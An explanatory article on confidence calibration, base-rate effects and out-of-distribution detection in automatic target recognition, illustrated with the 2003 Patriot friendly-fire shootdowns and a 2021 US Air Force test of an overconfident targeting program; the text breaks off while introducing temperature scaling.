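# Confidence calibration and out-of-distribution detection in autonomous target recognition

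## How a target classifier reports confidence, and how it can be wrong

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to target classes such as "tank" or "radar vehicle". It grew out of the work of radar operators in the Second World War, who played the returning signal as sound and learned to tell bombers from fighters by ear. Engineers later recorded the signals of known objects in a database and wrote programs that picked the stored object most likely to have produced a new signal. Convolutional neural networks, which learn the distinguishing features from labelled example images, now outperform those methods. Real images of an opponent's vehicles are often scarce, so developers also train the networks on synthetic ones.

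The classifier in an ATR system assigns an object to one of a set of classes and gives that choice a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.95 appears to mean that the label will be right 95 times out of 100. The actual accuracy is sometimes close to that, but it can also be far off, either because training left the scores too high or too low, or because the objects in front of the sensor differ from those in the training data.

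### From the sensor to the action

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, treat an autonomous system as a chain of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. An image's path through an ATR system fits this chain reasonably well.

Suppose a drone's camera records a frame of a road (an infrared camera or a radar could do the same job). A detection program searches the frame for patches that may hold an object and cuts one out, here a vehicle. The classifier computes a raw score for each of its classes and converts these into a confidence score for the highest-scoring class. The system accepts the label or acts on it only if the confidence is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, a vehicle that scores 0.83 as a tank passes. Depending on its design, the system may then draw a box on an operator's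 screen, add the vehicle to a list of proposed targets, or steer a munition towards it.

The confidence score covers only one step in this chain. A vehicle that the detection program overlooks never gets a score, so the program may have missed many targets even if the log is full of high scores. The label "tank" describes what a vehicle looks like, not whose it is, whether its crew has surrendered, or who is standing next to it.

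### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The same classifier can be part of a weapon that fires by itself or a program that advises a staff officer, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes between the two. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once a person has activated it. Sensor readings trigger the strike when they match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the shape, infrared signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. An autonomous weapon doesn't need AI, and the definition includes mines, some loitering munitions (which circle over an area until a target appears) and the close-in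 guns that shoot down missiles in the last seconds of their flight.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for the people who decide on attacks. The ICRC's 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* describes tools that combine satellite images, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals to produce analyses, recommendations and predictions.

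The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If an operator watches and can stop it, the weapon is still autonomous, and the directive calls it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, but its software may still find, track, identify and prioritise objects and choose when to fire.

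Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A classifier assigns objects to general types of this kind. So if an operator's only instruction is to attack whatever the software labels "tank", the operator has not selected a target in the directive's sense, and the weapon counts as autonomous. The directive applies only to weapon systems, which suggests that it does not cover a program that only draws up target lists.

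In practice, the line depends on orders as much as on engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American defence company Anduril. They can carry out a whole mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. The wording above comes from the directive's 2023 text, which the same article reports a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update.

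An inflated confidence score does harm in both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. In an autonomous weapon, there may be no further check after the score passes the threshold. A score of 0.83 against a threshold of 0.80 leads to a strike unless a supervisor steps in. In a decision-support system, a person reviews the output but may trust it too much. The ICRC calls an officer who attacks on the output alone a "human rubber stamp". It warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available information calls it into question, and notes that stress makes this worse.

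### Softmax and the closed set

Where does 0.83 come from? The last layer of a neural network produces one raw score per class, which engineers call a logit. Raw scores can be negative or larger than 1, and on their own they are hard to read. A function called softmax converts them in two steps. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score, which makes every value positive, and then divides each result by the sum of all of them:

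share of class k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_k is the raw score of class k and K is the number of classes. The largest share becomes the confidence score. Suppose the classifier knows four classes and gives a vehicle raw scores of 4 for tank, 2 for self-propelled gun, 1 for truck and 0 for bus. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 65.7. Dividing each by the total gives shares of 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02.

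These shares sum to 1 only because of the division. They have the form of probabilities, but they are calculated without comparing them to how often the classifier is right.

A classifier of this kind is closed-set, meaning it must choose one of its trained classes for every input. It has no output for "none of these", and with four classes the largest share can never fall below 0.25. An excavator on the road has tracks and a long arm, but the training data contains no excavators. It resembles all four classes less than the first vehicle did, so its raw scores might each be 3 points lower, at 1, −1, −2 and −3. Softmax would still return the same four shares, including 0.83 for "tank", so the excavator would pass the 0.80 threshold. The shares stay the same because subtracting the same amount from every raw score divides every exponential by the same factor, which cancels out.

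Real networks will not usually produce such a neat coincidence, but the example shows that softmax keeps the differences between class scores and discards their overall level. The confidence score therefore measures how well an object matches one known class compared with the others, and an object can resemble a tank more than a bus without resembling either very much. Developers can add a class called "other", but they have to supply examples for it, and it will help with excavators only if those examples include construction machinery.

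### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of all labels that a classifier gives with 90% confidence, 90% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the perfect case as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. In words: among the predictions with confidence p, the share of correct ones is p. Nobody can check this exactly, since confidence varies continuously and any test set is finite. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into groups (bins) of similar confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

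Here is the calculation for 100 test images.

| Confidence | Images | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of images × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.060 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 |
| All | 100 | 77 | 0.77 | | ECE = 0.080 |

The classifier is overconfident in every bin, by 8 percentage points on average. The gap is largest in the top bin, which matters most to anyone who acts only on high scores. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest a separate measure, the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and is 0.10 here.

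An ECE of 0.08 can still mislead. The bottom bin holds only ten images, so its accuracy can get no closer to 55% than 50% or 60%, and its gap is not evidence of miscalibration. Averaging can also hide poor calibration on one class. Suppose the 60 images in the top bin were 40 trucks, all labelled correctly, and 20 tanks, of which the classifier labelled 11 correctly. The total would still be 51 out of 60 and the ECE would not change, but the classifier would be right about only 55% of the tanks at a confidence of 0.95.

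A classifier can be accurate without being well calibrated, or well calibrated without being accurate. If 60% of the vehicles in a test set are trucks, a program that answers "truck, 0.60" to every image is perfectly calibrated on that set, with an ECE of zero, but it never identifies a tank. A classifier that labels 95% of the images correctly while always reporting 0.60 is accurate but poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.35.

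Guo and colleagues observed a milder version in real networks. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

Guo and colleagues begin their explanation with training, which lowers a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the share that the network gives to the correct class. The penalty is about 0.105 at a share of 0.90 and about 0.010 at 0.99, although the label is right both times. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the penalty further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. Greater depth and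 width and weaker regularisation (the restraints that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely) were all associated with poorer calibration, though Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation.

The finding is from 2017 and does not hold for every network built since. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some later families of image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Overconfidence can also be reduced with methods such as temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number before softmax. The only way to know whether a given classifier is overconfident is to test it.

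Guo and colleagues state that their calibration methods assume training, validation and test images from the same distribution, meaning the same mixture of objects seen in the same ways. A good ECE is therefore evidence that the confidence scores are reliable only for images from that distribution, and a weapon may encounter different images.

### Precision and false alarms

Calibration concerns the scores, but someone who has to act on the labels also needs to know how often the label "target" is wrong. Two measures of this are easy to confuse. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the system labels as targets. Precision is the share of objects labelled as targets that are targets.

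Suppose a test set holds 10,000 vehicles, of which 5,000 are tanks. The classifier finds 90% of the tanks, or 4,500. Its false alarm rate is 5%, so it also labels 250 of the other vehicles as tanks. Of its 4,750 tank labels, 4,500 are right, so its precision on this test set is high, at about 95%.

### Three ways in which use differs from training

Machine learning developers usually assume that the data in training, testing and use all come from one distribution, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. This assumption suits war poorly because, as the ICRC points out, training data can quickly lose their value once a conflict begins, as each side keeps changing its methods to act in ways its adversary does not expect. The resulting differences between training data and data in use take several forms, and each affects a confidence score differently.

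**Changed conditions** arise when the objects are known but the sensor, angle, background, season or weather is new. For example, a classifier trained on summer images of tanks on grass and dry earth may later have to recognise the same tanks in snow. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the correct label for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The causes they list include blurred cameras, worn mountings and heavier fog than the designers expected.

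A confidence score can partly reveal this difference. Snow or blur often brings the raw scores of the classes closer together, which lowers confidence. If the average confidence over a week falls from 0.90 to 0.70, somebody should find out why. But steady confidence does not show that accuracy has held, because a white background may push the network firmly towards the wrong class, and the scores then stay high while accuracy falls.

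**Changed base rate.** The base rate is the share of all objects encountered that are targets. Suppose the classifier with 95% precision on its test set, where half the vehicles were tanks, is used on a highway where 1 vehicle in 100 is a tank, and nothing else changes. Among 10,000 vehicles, it finds 90 of the 100 tanks but also labels 5% of the 9,900 other vehicles, or 495, as tanks. Its precision is now 90 out of 585, about 15%. Its overall accuracy rises from 92.5% to about 95%, because most of the vehicles are now not tanks and it classifies 95% of those correctly.

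A single confidence score cannot reveal that tanks have become rarer, because the score depends on the image, and each image looks as it did before. But the same score now corresponds to a lower probability that the vehicle is a tank. If a score of 0.90 was perfectly calibrated on the balanced test set, the odds for "tank" were 9 to 1. On the highway, the odds before seeing the image are 1 to 99, so the odds after seeing it are 9 to 99, or 1 chance in 12. A record of many labels can reveal the change, since the share of vehicles labelled as tanks falls from 47.5% to about 6%, but only if the images within each class have stayed the same.

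**Unknown class.** The object belongs to a class the classifier has no label for, like the excavator or an armoured vehicle that the opponent introduced after the developers finished collecting data. A closed-set classifier labels it as something else. Confidence sometimes falls because the object resembles several classes about equally. Hodge and colleagues cite a method by Hendrycks and Gimpel that treats a low value of the largest softmax share as a sign of unfamiliar input. But an unfamiliar object that shares one striking feature with a known class can score as high as a real member of that class.

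Research papers do not always distinguish a changed base rate from an unknown class. Hodge and colleagues use "label shift" for both. Their formula describes a change in how common each label is, but their drawing shows a new class. A targeting system needs a different remedy for each problem. A better estimate of how many targets are present corrects for a changed base rate but does not help with an object from an unknown class, such as an excavator.

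An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that differs from the training data because its class is new or its conditions have changed. A changed base rate produces no such input, so software that checks for unusual images will not detect the change. Inputs can also be unfamiliar to different degrees. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a sign detector in a car built for Europe. The designers never intended it to handle Chinese traffic signs, but it also may not have learned a European sign that appears in only a handful of training images.

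The correct label for an input can also change when the input itself does not, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift. When soldiers begin to use a civilian lorry for ammunition, its legal status changes but it looks the same, so the change cannot be seen in the image. The ICRC says that whether an object's use makes it a military objective depends on cues from the context, which generalised target profiles are ill-suited to capturing.

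### Rejection and AUROC

A system can reject an input, which means refusing to label it, because confidence is too low or because the input looks unfamiliar. If the system accepts only labels with a confidence above 0.90, it labels 60 of the 100 test images and gets 85% of them right, compared with 77% when it labels all 100. It leaves the other 40 unlabelled, including 26 that it would have labelled correctly.

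To reject unfamiliar inputs, a detector needs a different kind of score, one that measures how much an input differs from the training data. The usual measure of such a detector's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches against the share of familiar inputs that it flags by mistake, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. It is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for a perfect detector.

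One can calculate AUROC by hand for a small sample. Suppose three unfamiliar vehicles have strangeness scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four familiar ones have scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair an unfamiliar vehicle with a familiar one. The unfamiliar vehicles at 0.9 and 0.6 score higher than all four familiar ones, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two. The unfamiliar vehicle therefore scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83.

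The AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it does not show how the detector performs at the single threshold a fielded system uses. In the example, a threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three unfamiliar vehicles and flags no familiar ones. Catching the third requires a threshold below 0.3, which also flags two of the four familiar vehicles. Hodge and colleagues therefore advise developers to specify a maximum rate of false flags at a stated rate of detection, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

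## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: rare targets and broad target classes

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado bomber and an American F/A-18 fighter, killing three airmen. Patriot is an air and missile defence system that follows objects by radar and fires interceptor missiles at threats. In both shootdowns, its software had labelled a track (a series of radar returns that the computer attributes to one object) as an incoming enemy missile.

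Patriot's computer labeled a track as a member of a class if it met all the criteria that engineers had programmed for that class. The classifier was not a neural network and had not learned from example images, so the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues measured in deep networks played no part in the shootdowns. With either kind of classifier, a target class can be so broad that it includes friendly objects, and when targets are rare, most alarms can be false even if the classifier seldom errs.

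### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry into the shootdown of ZG710. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at nearly 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew on the ground was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, appeared on their screen, heading straight for them.

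The battery queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which should have returned a coded reply but did not. The track now met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. They fired this missile themselves, but they relied on the software's label, as the Army had trained them to do. The inquiry board thought that if they had waited, the change in the Tornado's flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify the track.

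The transponder's encrypted mode, Mode 4, passed a ground crew test before engine start. Yet the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a failed power supply, which might not have triggered a cockpit warning. The board judged that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The board counted the missing codes as another contributory factor, although a failed power supply might well have disabled Mode 1 too.

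The crew also knew little about the airspace around them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and found no negligence by the crew. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the planning of air routes. The British account explains more, because a silent transponder only leaves an aircraft unidentified, and the system labelled this one a missile because of its classification criteria.

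### How a broad class takes in a friendly aircraft

Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad", according to the Ministry of Defence, because they covered the many types available worldwide. The summary does not give the actual limits, but invented numbers can show the effect of broad criteria.

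Suppose one type of missile dives at 20 to 50 degrees and 700 to 900 metres per second, and another at 2 to 10 degrees and 230 to 300 metres per second. A rule that covers both has to accept slow, shallow tracks. A jet descending towards an airfield at 4 degrees and 240 metres per second will fit the rule if a radar lies ahead of it. If the enemy has only the fast type, accepting slow, shallow tracks misclassifies the jet as a missile without helping to detect any real ones.

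The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter, to match the known threat from Iraq. But criteria that narrow will miss a missile that intelligence has overlooked.

The IFF criterion should have kept friendly aircraft out of the class, but its reliability depended on the transponders and queries. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. It found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) cites evidence that operational testing had also revealed the confusion between aircraft and anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody had corrected it or included it in operator training.

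A learned classifier can also have an overly broad class, for instance if its developers group many military vehicles under one label and some of them look like civilian trucks. An investigator can read the limits in a rule and identify the one that needs tightening, but a neural network contains no list of limits to read.

### The F/A-18

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which fits the Pentagon's present definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the software in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). They apparently wanted a second look before anything fired. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the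 Army's study of the shootdowns.

On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, based on Central Command's summary of its investigation. A Patriot battery identified one of the jets as an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reached the same conclusion and judged that it was itself under attack. Each report made operators at the other sites more confident that the track was a missile.

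Central Command's summary did not explain how the operators could mistake a plane for a much faster missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Ding explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If that happened in April, the software classified a path that nothing had flown, whereas in March the Tornado's real flight path had fitted the wrong class. None of these accounts reports a fault in the F/A-18's transponder, and a ghost track has no transponder to query. Hawley believes that the interceptor's own seeker, which it carried for the final approach, found no missile and picked up the jet instead.

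The accounts differ on whether the launch was ordered. In Central Command's version, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's, the officer in charge there said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that they were in automatic mode, in which the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) supports Hawley's version, citing unnamed Army sources for an automated launch after that order. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had been with the battalion before and during the invasion. On this account, the order triggered the launch, although nobody had decided to fire. The details may never be certain, because according to Riggs none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

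The operators could have called up the track's speed on their screens, which would have helped them tell a jet from a missile, but Riggs's sources say the interceptors had launched before anyone could check. Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, had more time. Its screen first labeled the second F/A-18 "unknown" and then a ballistic missile. The officers had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. Patriot therefore had an "unknown" label, which a closed-set classifier lacks, but the label did not protect an aircraft once a false track met the criteria for a missile.

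### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, and that a classifier flags 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of friendly ones. Among 100,000 tracks, it flags 99 of the 100 hostile tracks and 999 of the 99,900 friendly ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged tracks are hostile, a precision of about 9%, even though the classifier classifies 99% of all tracks correctly.

The table applies the same classifier to 100,000 tracks at other base rates.

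| Hostile share of tracks | Hostile tracks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | about 25 | about 1,000 | 2% |

The last row is close to the conditions of 2003. The Defense Science Board reported that in 30 days coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, and it rounded the friendly-to-enemy ratio to 4,000 to 1. With 60 Patriot units in the field, there were potentially millions of chances for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown.

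Patriot made far fewer mistaken launches than a 1% error rate would imply. If each sortie counts as one track, a 1% rate would mean 410 mistakes. The batteries fired on two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements in all, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. To reduce that share to 1% with the same nine engagements of real missiles, Patriot would have needed a rate of no more than one mistaken engagement in about 450,000 sorties.

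These figures count only launches, which came after any checks the crews made. The software raised many more false alarms. Riggs describes hundreds of false missile tracks. The day after the F/A-18 was lost, the battery that had fired saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had the authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire.

A second classifier can make up for a low base rate if its errors are independent of the first's. In the example with 1 hostile track in 1,000, the odds that a track is hostile are 1 to 999 before any alarm. An alarm is 99 times as likely for a hostile track as for a friendly one (99% against 1%), so it raises the odds to 99 to 999, which is the 9% above. An alarm from a second, equally accurate classifier with independent errors multiplies the odds by 99 again, to 9,801 to 999, or about 91%. If the same fault causes both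 alarms, the probability stays at 9%. Interference between radars is a fault of this kind, so the agreement among the two batteries and the command centre near Karbala was much weaker evidence than it must have seemed.

### Correcting a confidence score for a new base rate

When a classifier reports a calibrated confidence score, the same reasoning gives a correction. The score already includes the base rate of the test set, so one has to divide that out and put in the base rate of the place of use:

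corrected odds = [p / (1 − p)] × [b_use / (1 − b_use)] ÷ [b_test / (1 − b_test)]

Here p is the confidence that the object is a target, b_test is the share of targets in the test set, and b_use is their share in use. In the earlier highway example, the score of 0.90 came from a test set that was half tanks, and 1 vehicle in 100 on the road is a tank. The formula gives odds of 9 × 1/99 ÷ 1, or 9/99. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability of about 0.08.

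The formula also gives the threshold a system would need. For a label to be 90% likely to be right where 1 object in 100 is a target, the uncorrected score must be about 0.999. Where 1 in 4,000 is a target, the score must be about 0.99997, which corresponds to roughly one error in 36,000 such labels. Checking that a classifier is calibrated at that level would take a very large test set.

The correction assumes that targets and non-targets each look the same in use as they did in the test, so it would not have helped with ghost tracks if the test included none. It also requires an estimate of the new base rate, and an error in that estimate can change the result greatly. If the true share of targets is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the probability falls from about 8% to below 1%.

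The average over a campaign is also not always the right figure to use. Riggs attended intelligence briefings that predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads in the gap near Karbala, where the F/A-18 later went down. The crews there had good reason to think that the chance of a track being a missile was higher than 1 in 4,000. During a real salvo, half the tracks in a battery's sector might be hostile, and the classifier in the table would then be right in 99% of its alarms.

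### The case for automation, and what changed

The argument for Patriot's largely automatic design is that it must handle such salvos. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require this automation. It also judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

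Hawley, who had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode, also thinks it is necessary in some situations, because operators who have to approve each step could not keep up with a large number of incoming missiles. He objects to where the Army used it. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the tolerance for risk was very high. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where tracks are far more ambiguous.

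The Board recommended fixing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and improving data exchange between air defence systems. It also wanted operators to have more control over major actions, which would mean new software, displays and training. The British board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The commander who reviewed its findings added an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning covering every type of failure.

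After the loss of the F/A-18, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. This prevented further mistakes, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

The Army later added more oversight of decisions to fire, and instructors now teach trainees to question the system's classifications. Ding reports changes to the software and displays as well. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

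Ding blames the way the Army bought the system. Raytheon, the manufacturer, left operator feedback until development was nearly complete, when changing the basic design was too costly. That delay explains the IFF and anti-radiation missile problems well, since both were known before the war. Ding regards the ghost tracks as harder to foresee during development. But according to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, a battery in Jordan had already seen false missile tracks by the time of the invasion, and the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait never received the information.

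Air defences have shot down more friendly aircraft since then. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The aircraft was again mistaken for a missile, this time an anti-ship cruise missile, according to the Navy investigation described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), which gave no cause. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) notes that most observers suspected a Patriot battery, but anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

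## The US Air Force test of 2021: 90% confident, about 25% right

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a test in which an experimental target recognition program was about 25% accurate but 90% confident. Simpson was then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The program had learned from examples, unlike Patriot's classifier, which applied criteria that engineers had written. The test images differed from its training examples.

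### What Simpson reported

The original account is Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well at first, when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Simpson worried less about the errors than about the program's confidence in them. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the Air Force for giving it the wrong training data.

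Some retellings changed the details. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes the target as a surface-to-air missile. The original wording was "surface-to-surface", as quoted in Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (13 December 2021). HotHardware perhaps made the change because the original report mentions elsewhere how hard it is to get pictures of Chinese and Russian surface-to-air missiles. Its article also calls the 90% a "confidence interval", which is a range of plausible values for a measurement, not a score attached to a label. A later Military Times article says the 25% was "in real conditions", but the original describes only a test.

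Only Simpson's remarks are public, and they include no data or sample size, so both figures need interpretation. The 25% may be the share of labels that were right or the share of missiles that the program found. The 90% is probably the average confidence score, but it could be the share of labels that scored above some threshold. If the 90% is average confidence and the 25% is the share of correct labels, the scores corresponded to about 10 errors in every 100 labels, but the program made about 75. The ECE was then at least about 0.65, because the weighted average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin cannot be smaller than the overall gap.

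Even with a small sample, the program's accuracy would be far below its stated 90% confidence. If it got 5 labels right out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from roughly 10% to 50%. With 50 right out of 200, the interval would run from about 19% to 32%. These calculations assume independent images, however, and twenty frames of one site from a single flight would provide little more information than one frame.

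The cause of the drop in accuracy is harder to determine, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and Simpson did not say how much each contributed. He also gave no figure for the program's accuracy on the first set of images.

Defense One calls the program an example of "brittle AI", a term from a 2020 report by Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator. A brittle algorithm cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Cummings traces this to training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Developers of self-driving cars can photograph more pedestrians, but armed forces may have plenty of overhead images of a weapon and almost none from any other angle. In Simpson's test, the training data apparently had too few overhead images instead.

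### How training produces overconfidence

Part of the explanation applies to neural networks in general. Guo and colleagues argued in 2017 that even after a network classifies its training images correctly, it can still lower its training penalty by becoming more confident.

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked this process while training a 50-layer ResNet for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its ECE was lowest at about epoch 60. By epoch 200, accuracy had risen slightly further, but calibration had worsened.

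Xie and colleagues then divided the images into two groups according to the network's confidence at epoch 60. With further training, its confidence on the uncertain images rose until it nearly equalled its confidence on the others. The network's scores had earlier separated hard images from easy ones, but later training largely removed the difference. The same pattern appeared in a vision transformer and in a language model. As a remedy, they keep a copy of the early network and penalise the final network when its predictions differ from the copy's.

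This kind of overconfidence is too small to explain the gap of 65 percentage points in the Air Force test. Without the remedy, the final network had an ECE of about 3% on CIFAR-10, and a network of the same design had an ECE of about 9% on the harder CIFAR-100. In both cases the test images resembled the training images.

### Why a new view harms accuracy and calibration together

A network computes the raw score for each class from visual features learned in training. Suppose it learned "missile launcher" from oblique images, which show a long cylinder on a wheeled chassis with a cab in front. From overhead, the same vehicle is a narrow rectangle with a shadow. The features that identified it are missing, and the rectangle may match features the network associates with fuel trucks. The raw score for "fuel truck" then rises well above the others, and softmax turns the difference into a high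 confidence score.

The wrong label and the high score therefore both occur because the features no longer indicate the classes they did in training.

A different sensor can have this effect even when the shape stays the same. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, attribute much of the overconfidence on changed images to fine detail such as texture and noise. Networks use this detail as a shortcut to the right label, but it varies more than shape does between sensors and lighting conditions. Zhang and colleagues filtered fine detail out of some training images, much as JPEG compression does, and added a constraint to keep the network well calibrated on familiar images. On tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data, their method had an ECE of 2.4%, against 12.2% with standard training.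 This result supports their explanation for a change of sensor, but the method may help less with a change from an oblique to an overhead view, which also alters the visible shape.

Calibration can fail even when the change in the data would seem trivial to a person. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes a network trained to read digits from two collections, one of postal digits and one of house numbers. The network's ECE was 1.5% on those collections and 16.2% on a third collection of other handwritten digits.

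### Temperature scaling

The standard remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before softmax:

share of class k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

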